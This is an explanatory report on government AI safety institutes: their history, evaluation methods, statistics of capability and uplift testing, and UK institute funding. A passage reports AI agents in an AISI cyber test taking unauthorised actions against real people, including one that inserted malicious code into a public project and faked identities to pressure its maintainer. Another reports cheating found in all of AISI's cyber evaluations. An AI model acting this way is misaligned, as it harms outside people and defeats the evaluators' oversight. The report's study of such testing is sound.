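# Government institutions for AI standards and safety assurance

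## What are government AI safety institutes, and what are they for?

A government AI safety institute is a public body, with a mostly technical staff, that tests AI models and works out how to measure their risks. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The European Union, Singapore, Canada and France have bodies that do some of the same work. The British and American institutes cannot order a company to change or withhold a model.

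### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, most of what anyone knew about the dangers of a frontier model came from the company that had built it. Company staff designed the tests, ran them and chose which results to publish. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, with its safeguards, does not pose a given risk above a stated level. If a company told a minister that its new model could not help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the minister could do little except trust that claim. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plan for the British institute, conceded that governments and other outsiders were "unable to verify the results" of companies' in-house evaluations.

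Government was short of people as well as access. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, wrote in a progress report that the responsible department had "just one AI researcher" when he arrived in June 2023.

Ministers gave several reasons for having a government body test AI models, some better than others. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press notice from the launch, says developers should not be "marking their own homework". That is a good argument for outside testing, but a university or charity could also do it, and a few nonprofit groups were already testing models by early 2023. Ministers also complained that firms' research into their own safety followed no common standard of quality. This was true, but a government can commission a common standard without running a laboratory.

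Secrecy is a stronger argument for government testing. To find out whether a model reveals useful information about a chemical or biological weapon, testers have to know which information is useful, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified, so even an honest company cannot run such a test alone. The UK government also hoped that the institute could pass safety information between rival companies, because competition law and worries about intellectual property discourage them from sharing it directly.

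### The taskforce, the summit and the first institutes

The British institute began as a temporary team. The government announced it as the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Technology secretary Michelle Donelan told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced on 26 October that a permanent institute would follow. The government published the institute's functions on 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

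At the summit, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* describes a smaller but more practical agreement between 11 countries and the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. The United States announced its own institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

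The new British body took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). So the people who tested models were no longer responsible for getting government to use them. Their first assignment was pre-deployment testing, or evaluating models before their release, and ministers wanted the arrangements in place before the next year's models appeared.

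The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The American institute changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI of every kind.

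The last of these changes is a matter of vocabulary. According to NIST's *Super intelligence* page, the agency is rewording its communications to comply with an executive order of 29 September 2026. The 2025 changes were more substantial. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisting that the British institute's work "won't change", but it also ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects. The 2023 plan had included biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early evaluation topics, so its declared remit, at least, had narrowed. The institute had also gained a team on criminal misuse.

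In Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", but the task list in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) changed less than this suggests. The centre still had to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The department added duties about competition, such as assessing rival countries' AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

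### The usual functions

Araujo and colleagues wrote when the institute model was a year old, and their typology is now best read as history. They called the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and found that each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They sorted the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation as part of all three. In October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The Japanese institute had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use other institutes' tests.

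In practice, testing came first. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or could carry out long sequences of actions by itself, and how easily users could get around its safeguards. Research on how to measure models is closely tied to this work. Testers can easily underestimate a model, for instance by writing poor prompts or by giving it too little time or too few tools, and the 2023 plan already listed this gap as a research problem. Some of the research produces software, such as Inspect, the testing framework that the British institute gives away. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes now use it.

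The American institute focuses more on guidance than its counterparts do, as one would expect from a body inside a measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's job is to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. Britain's AI Security Institute mainly informs government. It describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which in practice means telling ministers and officials what the newest models can do.

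The institutes also coordinate across borders. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes commits members to "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance, so that results from one country can be interpreted in another. In December 2025, the US centre hosted members in San Diego to compare practices in automated testing. NIST (2026) called the outcome a "preliminary consensus" and said the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network. Members can pursue both technical alignment and national interests when discussing how to run a benchmark, but the two may be harder to reconcile once a shared method starts to favour one country's companies.

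Araujo and colleagues collected the objections that critics raised from the start: the institutes were too specialised, duplicated existing standards bodies, and were too close to the companies they tested. The reply on specialisation is fairly convincing, since a small expert team can keep up with a fast-moving field and a ministry responsible for everything to do with AI probably cannot. The concern about closeness is harder to answer, because an institute that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Araujo and colleagues respond that a government body is at least harder to capture than a tester run by industry, which is reasonable but only partly addresses the concern.

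### Measuring, standard-setting, checking and enforcing

Approving an AI model and setting the standard for it are separate jobs done by different bodies, though people often speak of an institute doing either one. A hypothetical test shows where one job ends and the next begins.

Suppose a tester wants to measure a model's uplift on a dangerous biological task, meaning how much better amateurs do the task with the model than with other resources alone. The tester recruits 100 people without laboratory training and gives them a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Half may use the internet, and the other half may use both the internet and the model. Ten people succeed in the first group and fifteen in the second, so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so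 the model could be useless or could more than double an amateur's chance of success.

The UK institute and the US centre are measuring bodies. Their job is to produce that number, with its margin of error, and neither has to say whether 10 points is too many. The UK government said in 2023 that its institute would not designate any system as "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

Another laboratory could repeat the uplift test with graduate biologists, allow a week instead of a day, or switch off the model's safeguards, and it would get a different result. A standard for uplift tests would settle such choices in advance. A standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out requirements or methods. The best-known such body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which does not test models itself. Its members are national standards organisations,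 and its drafts go through several rounds of comment and voting.

The US centre works one step earlier, on guidance for measuring uplift. It put out a draft in November 2026, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened to public comment until 22 February 2027. The final version will come from one national agency, and others may adopt or ignore it. It has little settled practice to build on, so for now the people who measure uplift largely have to devise their own methods. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about an earlier draft on a simpler kind of test, NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

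**Checking conformity.** Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. In the example, an auditor would check whether both groups had the same time and instructions, and whether the laboratory reported its margin of error. The auditor would not need to repeat the experiment. Private firms usually do this kind of work, which raises the question of who vouches for them.

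Accreditation is official recognition that a testing or auditing body is competent. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) provides it in Britain, and NIST runs a laboratory accreditation programme in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK institute help define what makes a good AI testing firm and that UKAS then accredit the firms that qualify.

**Enforcing** is the role of a regulator, which can decide that 10 points is unacceptable and make the company act on that decision. Among the bodies discussed here, only the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission responsible for the AI Act, has this role. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as "much broader and stronger" than that of the first-wave institutes. It also has a safety unit and carries out evaluations, so it both measures and enforces.

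| Body | Measures | Writes standards | Checks conformity | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Yes | No, but its research and software can feed into them | No | No |
| US centre | Yes | Drafts voluntary guidance and helps industry with standards | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Oversees codes of practice | Yes, against the law's requirements | Yes |
| ISO | No | Yes | No | No |
| National accreditation body | No | No | Accredits the firms that check | No |

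People disagree about whether the same institution should both measure and enforce. Araujo and colleagues thought the first institutes benefited from having no enforcement powers, because they avoided much of the political fighting and the procedures that a regulator needs in order to be fair. A company may also show more to a tester who cannot fine it. But an institute without these powers cannot stop a release when the result is bad. If the uplift in the example were 40 points instead of 10, the UK institute could warn the company and inform ministers, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

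Voluntary testing may also depend on the threat of regulation. Araujo and colleagues suggest that firms opened their models to the institutes partly because refusing might have brought tougher rules. That pressure works only while companies believe such rules could come. Britain has not introduced them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing three years after Bletchley, describe an institute that still relies on companies' goodwill for access.

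## What does a government need in order to test an advanced AI model?

To test a frontier model, a government needs skilled people, tasks that the model has not seen before, access to the model, computing power and a secure place to run the tests. It also needs time, ideally several weeks before the release. A government with enough money can buy computing power quickly, but experienced testers and good tasks take longer to develop, and funding does not oblige a company to share its model.

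Suppose officials want to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network by itself. Testers have to define that risk precisely, build or buy suitable tasks, get access to the model and bring out its full ability. Then they run and grade its attempts, work out the margin of error and report the result.

### Choosing the risk and building the tasks

A question such as "Could this model hack a company?" is too vague to test, so testers begin with a risk model, which sets out the steps an attacker would take and what the AI model might contribute to each. To hack a company, an attacker has to find a way into the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy the data. A poor score on one step is weak evidence about the others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK institute AISI published in October 2024, says performance can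 vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. Testers should also match their prompts to the attacker's skill. If officials are worried about amateurs, AISI suggests copying prompts from recorded sessions with real novices.

A good penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their own systems, could write much of this risk model. For chemical and biological weapons, where much of the knowledge is secret, a government needs scientists with security clearance and rooms where they can handle classified material.

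Ideally, testers also decide in advance which score would be alarming. Otherwise, a company or a minister can explain away a high score afterwards. AISI was still working on such thresholds in 2024.

Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges. An engineer hides a string of text, the flag, in a target computer, and the model passes if it finds the flag. Engineers can also build a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers can safely try attacks and defences. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Building a range requires people who know how real networks fail, and they have to check that the intended route through it works.

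Testers also need a baseline. If a model solves 20% of the tasks, officials will want to know how many a professional or last year's model would solve. So AISI runs its tests on older models and on people, which means it has to find the people and make sure they try hard.

A government can get some of what it needs from others instead of building everything itself. AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations in November 2024, and it has worked with Irregular, a security firm that has its own private cyber tests. Public tests are free, but their answers may be in the internet text that developers use to train models, and a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the work.

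Testers therefore keep their most important tasks secret. This protects the result but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks. Tasks are also hard to keep secret during the test, because a company receives any task sent to a model on its servers. The tester needs an agreement that the company will not keep the task or train on it, and a steady supply of new tasks in case an old one leaks.

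### What different kinds of access reveal

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but such tests come too late to influence the release, and the company's filters may hide what the model can do. If the model refuses to attack a target computer in a test, the tester may not know whether it lacks the skill or is following its safety training.

Companies can offer outside testers much more than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the options, and the table below draws largely on it. Fine-tuning, in the fourth row, means giving a model extra training on chosen examples.

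| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get from the released model | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without refusal training, or with filters switched off | Something closer to the model's underlying ability | Whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer | Whether the model failed, refused or seemed to hold back | Whether the text reflects everything behind the answer |
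| Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Whether a little training brings out a dangerous ability, and more exact estimates of how often it appears | Behaviour that only an inspection of the model's workings would reveal |
| Internal weights and activity | Hidden abilities and behaviour that ordinary questions miss | How to interpret much of what is there |
| Company documents | What the training data covered, and whether the company's own tests were sound | Whether the documents are complete |

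Testers could probably run the hacking test with just a version of the model that has its filters off and a view of its reasoning traces. To judge the safeguards, they have to switch the filters back on and try to get past them. Company documents help with both tests because they show what the company has already tried. OpenAI once assured METR, an American nonprofit that tests how much models can do on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but it does not replace seeing the results.

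People in the field call the lowest level of access "black-box" and the highest "white-box", with "grey-box" in between, but they define these levels differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, includes training data and development documents in white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model separately from access to it. A company that promises white-box access could therefore sincerely believe that it owes the tester no documents.

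Companies' main argument against deeper access is security. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test among the dangers. The usual reply is that companies can keep the model on their own servers and let testers examine it through a controlled interface or on site. This deals fairly well with theft of the weights but does less about what testers learn, since a tester who finds a way around a company's filters still knows it after losing access.

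The length of access matters as much as the depth. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 the UK institute and the testing firm Apollo Research had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

Less than a week is very little time by AISI's 2024 estimates. AISI expected quick automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with more manual work would take one to two weeks to run. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, would take several weeks. Testing software has since improved, but this still leaves little time to repair a broken test or follow up a surprising result.

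### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model often scores well below its ability when it is first tested. Closing that gap is called elicitation. AISI's engineers do this by rewriting prompts, adjusting the model's settings, fine-tuning it or breaking its safeguards. They also build scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep files and try again after an error.

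Elicitation, such as improving prompts, can also push scores too high. If engineers spend a week improving prompts on the same 50 tasks they later use for the test, they will have tailored the prompts to those tasks. AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks, one for elicitation and one for the final test.

The best recent evidence on elicitation concerns computing power. Models process text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Testers limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, and a low limit cuts off a model that is still making progress.

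AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows how much the token cap can affect test results. The institute measured the length of a cyber task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, then estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models it tested, that length was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure would have underestimated the models sevenfold on this measure. No model finished The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

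Extra computing raises scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, a far larger budget added only 0.3 points. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where testers already allowed up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget also added 0.3 points.

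The researchers scored answers generously. A model could submit up to 999 answers to most questions, and one correct answer counted as a success even if the model later gave a different one. In half the attempts on the main benchmarks, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

In hacking tests, it is realistic to tell the model whether an attempt worked, because attackers can usually see whether they have got in. But a novice asking about biology has no answer key and might act on a wrong answer. Testers therefore have to use the risk model to decide how many tries and how much computing power a real attacker would have.

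### Running and grading the attempts

Testers need software that gives the tasks to the model and records what happens. AISI uses Inspect, which it released in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three parts:

- The dataset contains the tasks, with correct answers or instructions for marking.
- The solver controls how the model works on a task. A simple solver passes on the question and collects the answer, and a more complex one gives the model tools and lets it take hundreds of steps.
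- The scorer marks the result.

For the hacking test, the dataset would describe 50 target computers and their flags. The solver would give the model a command line and a limit of 50 million tokens, and the scorer would check whether the model had found the flag. According to AISI's *Inspect* documentation, a tester can switch to another company's model by changing one setting, so it is easy to run the same test on rival models. The software can also isolate any code the model writes, keep a full log and let a person attempt the same tasks to set a baseline.

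METR built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months, then gave up its in-house system and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. AISI reported that by June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed code and a companion library offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. A new institute can therefore start testing without spending a year on software, and it can rerun another institute's test more or less exactly.

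Inspect is only part of what a tester needs. In the same month, AISI published an "Engineering Playbook" describing the rest, including isolated machines for untrusted code and a controlled connection to companies' models that tracks every request and its cost. When a company hosts a model, the model runs on the company's computers and the tester pays for the tokens. But to test a big open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the institute may need its own supercomputer.

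A test that is not properly isolated can affect people outside it. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with internet access on. The companies' misuse filters were off, as is common in such tests. In 10 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

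AISI stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. The institute has since begun to add live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Any government that wants to test models at full strength will need its own security team as well as researchers.

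Grading is simple when the answer is a flag. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. Experts write a marking guide, another AI model applies it, and the testers compare its marks with those of human experts. In either case, a plain pass rate can mislead. AISI warns that software bugs can stop a capable model from finishing a task, which makes its score too low. Cheating makes scores too high, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its cyber capability evaluations.

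To catch these problems, testers have to check each step the model took. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI analysed 6,390 records of test runs for faults such as refusals and misused tools. Many evaluation records would fill dozens of pages. At 15 minutes per record, one person would need about 1,600 hours to read them all, so institutes need software to find the parts worth reading.

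### How precise is a pass rate?

Say the new model solves 10 of the 50 hacking tasks, a pass rate of 20%. Officials care less about those 50 tasks than about the far larger number of situations a real attacker might face. If the 50 are an independent random sample of those situations, the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. With p = 0.20 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.16/50) = 0.057, so the margin is about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. With 800 tasks, the margin falls to about 3 points. Testers have to write 16 times as many tasks to make the result four times as precise.

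When a model fails every task, the formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero. A model with a true success rate of nearly 6% would still fail all 50 tasks about one time in twenty. For a dangerous ability, a 6% success rate could matter a great deal, because an attacker can keep trying.

Good tasks are expensive, so a tester might be tempted to run each of the 50 tasks 16 times and treat the outcome as 800 results. This makes the margin of error look much smaller than it is. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i, and let σ² be the variance of those chances across all possible tasks. With k attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the overall pass rate is

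σ²/n + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (nk)

The σ²/n part reflects luck in the choice of tasks. It does not contain k, so extra attempts cannot reduce it. They reduce only the other part, which reflects luck within each attempt.

The next table compares two models with the same 20% pass rate. Model A always solves a fifth of the possible tasks and never solves the rest. Model B has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half and no chance of solving any in the other half.

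| Test | Margin if all attempts were independent | True margin, model A | True margin, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±11 points | ±11 | ±11 |
| 50 tasks, 16 attempts each | ±3 | ±11 | ±6 |
| 50 tasks, unlimited attempts | 0 | ±11 | ±5.5 |
| 800 tasks, 1 attempt each | ±3 | ±3 | ±3 |

A tester learns nothing new about model A by repeating the tasks, because each task always turns out the same way. Repeating them makes the result for model B more precise, but even unlimited attempts leave it less precise than one attempt at each of 800 tasks would.

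The same effect appeared when *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models five times on each of 15 tasks. Margins of error that ignored the repetition were about 1.5 times too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found a similar problem with related questions. On some popular benchmarks, a standard error that accounts for groups of related questions can be more than three times as large as one that treats every question as independent.

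Repeated attempts are still useful because they show how reliable a model is and can reveal a rare success. But no formula accounts for the other sources of error. If the tasks are unlike real attacks or the elicitation was poor, the result of an 800-task test will be wrong despite its small margin of error.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

The hacking test measures what a model can do alone. For biological weapons, governments also want to measure uplift, which requires testing people. The made-up experiment in the first section used the basic design, in which one group could use the model and a control group could not. In a real study, researchers also assign people to the groups at random and decide in advance which outcome to measure.

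Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more motivated or more skilled than people who do not. The control group shows what novices could have done anyway with a search engine. Graders must be able to measure the outcome without knowing who had the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Two couriers collected the two groups' samples and shuffled them together before grading, so the graders could not tell which group had produced each sample.

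Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The trial was too small to provide strong evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% in the AI group and 19% in the internet group. They later estimated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

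A standard approximation shows why low success rates cause so much trouble. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, each group needs about 80. A rise from 5% to 10% is also a doubling, but each group would need about 430.

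The trial had only 153 participants, but it ran for eight weeks, with a four-hour session every weekday. Based on average attendance, participants spent more than 22,000 paid hours in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological work. They also needed safety training, and the researchers needed approval from an ethics board. Few AI institutes have such facilities, so most need a university or private laboratory as a partner.

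Such trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still in the laboratory. An uplift trial of this size cannot finish in the few weeks before a release. It is more useful as a check on cheaper tests, because it shows which benchmark scores correspond to real gains in the laboratory.

Researchers can save money by leaving out the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used written and computer-based tasks, with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 people who had studied science or technology. Such a study is much easier to repeat when a new model appears, but it cannot measure manual skill. Lack of manual skill was a serious obstacle for the novices in the laboratory trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

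### Reporting the result, and what runs short

A pass rate means little without the test conditions. A useful report gives the exact version of the model, the state of its filters, the tools and token budget, the number of tasks and attempts, and the margin of error. McFadyen and colleagues recommend showing how the score changes as the computing budget grows, so that readers can see whether it was still rising when the test stopped. These details also help countries compare results. National institutes that tested models together found that small changes in method could have a large effect on the outcome, as AISI noted in 2025. Testers may have to leave some details out of the public version, such as a working method for bypassing a company's safeguards.

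Computing power is probably not the scarcest resource, at least for cyber tests. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, or 535 runs, with up to 50 million tokens per run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), runs with the same cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, the full evaluation would cost a little over $5,000 per model. Even the US centre could afford that. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

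Computing costs rise when testers try many settings or use longer tasks. In one test outside AISI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program. AISI was worried enough about these costs to write a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough. In AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), the tool cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores much. Those trials used public benchmarks with many repetitions, so a test with fewer repetitions would probably save less.

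Skilled staff are harder to find. The UK institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them its "most critical asset", although it pays less than private companies. The same few specialists may have to write the secret tasks, improve the elicitation and work out whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. Time with an unreleased model is at least as scarce. The company decides when to hand the model over, so even an institute with plenty of staff and computing power may have only a few days to test it.

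## How is the UK AI Security Institute organised and funded?

The UK AI Security Institute is a unit of central government with an average budget of about £60 million a year, not counting an extra £120 million the Treasury announced in October 2026. No Act of Parliament set it up or defines its job. Ministers can therefore move it, rename it or change what it studies without a vote in Parliament, and have done all three since the start of 2025.

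### Who runs it

Until 2026 the institute was a directorate, or division, of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. Responsibility for the institute would go to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

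The AI Security Institute's website still describes it as part of DSIT, but the Cabinet Office now handles its public business. In September the Cabinet Office announced a change in the institute's leadership. In October the programme for a hearing in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) inquiry listed the institute's director on a panel with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official.

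That director was Henry de Zoete, who leads the institute with Nate Burnikell. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned Burnham in November about the growing risks of AI. The responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet as minister for AI and holds posts in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

A new AI Taskforce also sits at the centre of government, to set overall AI strategy and find ways for AI to help economic growth and public services. It has no direct connection with the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads the new taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

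Jade Leung has a role in both the institute and the taskforce. Until the end of September 2026 she was the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

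*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the business committee, praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but pointed out that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The lack of legislation affects how secure the institute's future is, as well as its power over companies. Ministers cannot remove the duties of a regulator created by statute without going back to Parliament. The institute's duties come from ministers' announcements, so a future government could merge it into another unit or close it as quickly as this one moved it.

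### Staff, hiring and computing

According to DSIT's last annual report (DSIT, 2026), the institute has more than 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026. Its senior staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

Most of the technical work involves following the development of AI, testing models for risks to national security and public safety, and finding remedies. The remedies include better safeguards and research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and control (limiting the damage if they do not). Other staff deal with AI companies, brief policymakers and share findings with allied governments.

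The civil service normally has to hire on merit after a fair and open competition, which is slow compared with AI companies that can make an offer within days. The institute describes its structure as "unique" within government and compares it to a startup's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. They cite support for urgent and specialist recruitment from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring.

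People probably accept lower pay because they can work on models before release and because ministers may act on what they find. But departures can easily damage an organisation that hires this way. When Leung stepped back, the Prime Minister lost his full-time AI adviser and the institute lost its full-time technology chief. The business committee wrote that the institute's access to talent had to be "protected and strengthened".

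Computing is less of a worry because the institute does not have to buy its own supercomputer. In 2023, ministers promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing. The pool includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer the government launched at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The government has committed £1 billion to make the pool 20 times larger.

### Where the money comes from

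The institute was first funded by the £100 million that the government gave its predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in 2023 as start-up money, not an annual budget. When ministers set up the permanent institute that November, they promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money.

DSIT listed £240 million for the Institute in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. That is a lot for a testing body, but only about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the period.

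In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million to the institute's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The Treasury gave yearly figures for some other items in the package, but only a total for the institute. If the institute spends the extra money over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will average about £100 million a year in that period.

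| Money | Amount | Annual or total? | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding, 2023 | £100 million | Total | The taskforce that became the institute |
| Research budget, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | Total for four years | The institute |
| Budget package, October 2026 | £120 million | Total | The institute, on top of the £240 million |
| Budget package, October 2026 | £100 million | Total | The separate AI Biosecurity Lab |

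In November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) advertised another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That figure can make the institute look richer than it is, since the institute's £120 million is less than a quarter of it.

The AI Biosecurity Lab is also a different organisation, and will be an independent non-profit. It will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, whereas the institute tests whether AI models are dangerous. In addition to £100 million from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI's half is computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic's is credits,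 access and technical support, so neither company is giving cash.

Official measures give little basis for judging whether the institute is good value. DSIT listed its work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator was the share of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful content online. The quality and amount of the institute's testing would not affect that figure, which was 66% in mid-2025.

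### Research grants and agreements with companies

The institute does its own research and also funds outside work, including through the Alignment Project, which supports research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Grants let the institute support research that is too slow to fit into a two-week test and draw on academics who would not join the civil service.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless warn the institute against becoming a research funder, because funding research could overstretch its technical staff. The concern is reasonable, since people who understand alignment have to read the applications and follow the projects, and the institute needs the same people when a company hands over a new model. Handing the administration to a research council would save them some time, but they would still have to judge which projects are worth funding.

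The institute has two kinds of agreements with companies. Access agreements cover model testing, and DSIT reported that the institute had signed them with the major frontier developers. Research agreements cover joint work. The institute's new research agreement with Google DeepMind is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what both sides intend to do without legally binding them.

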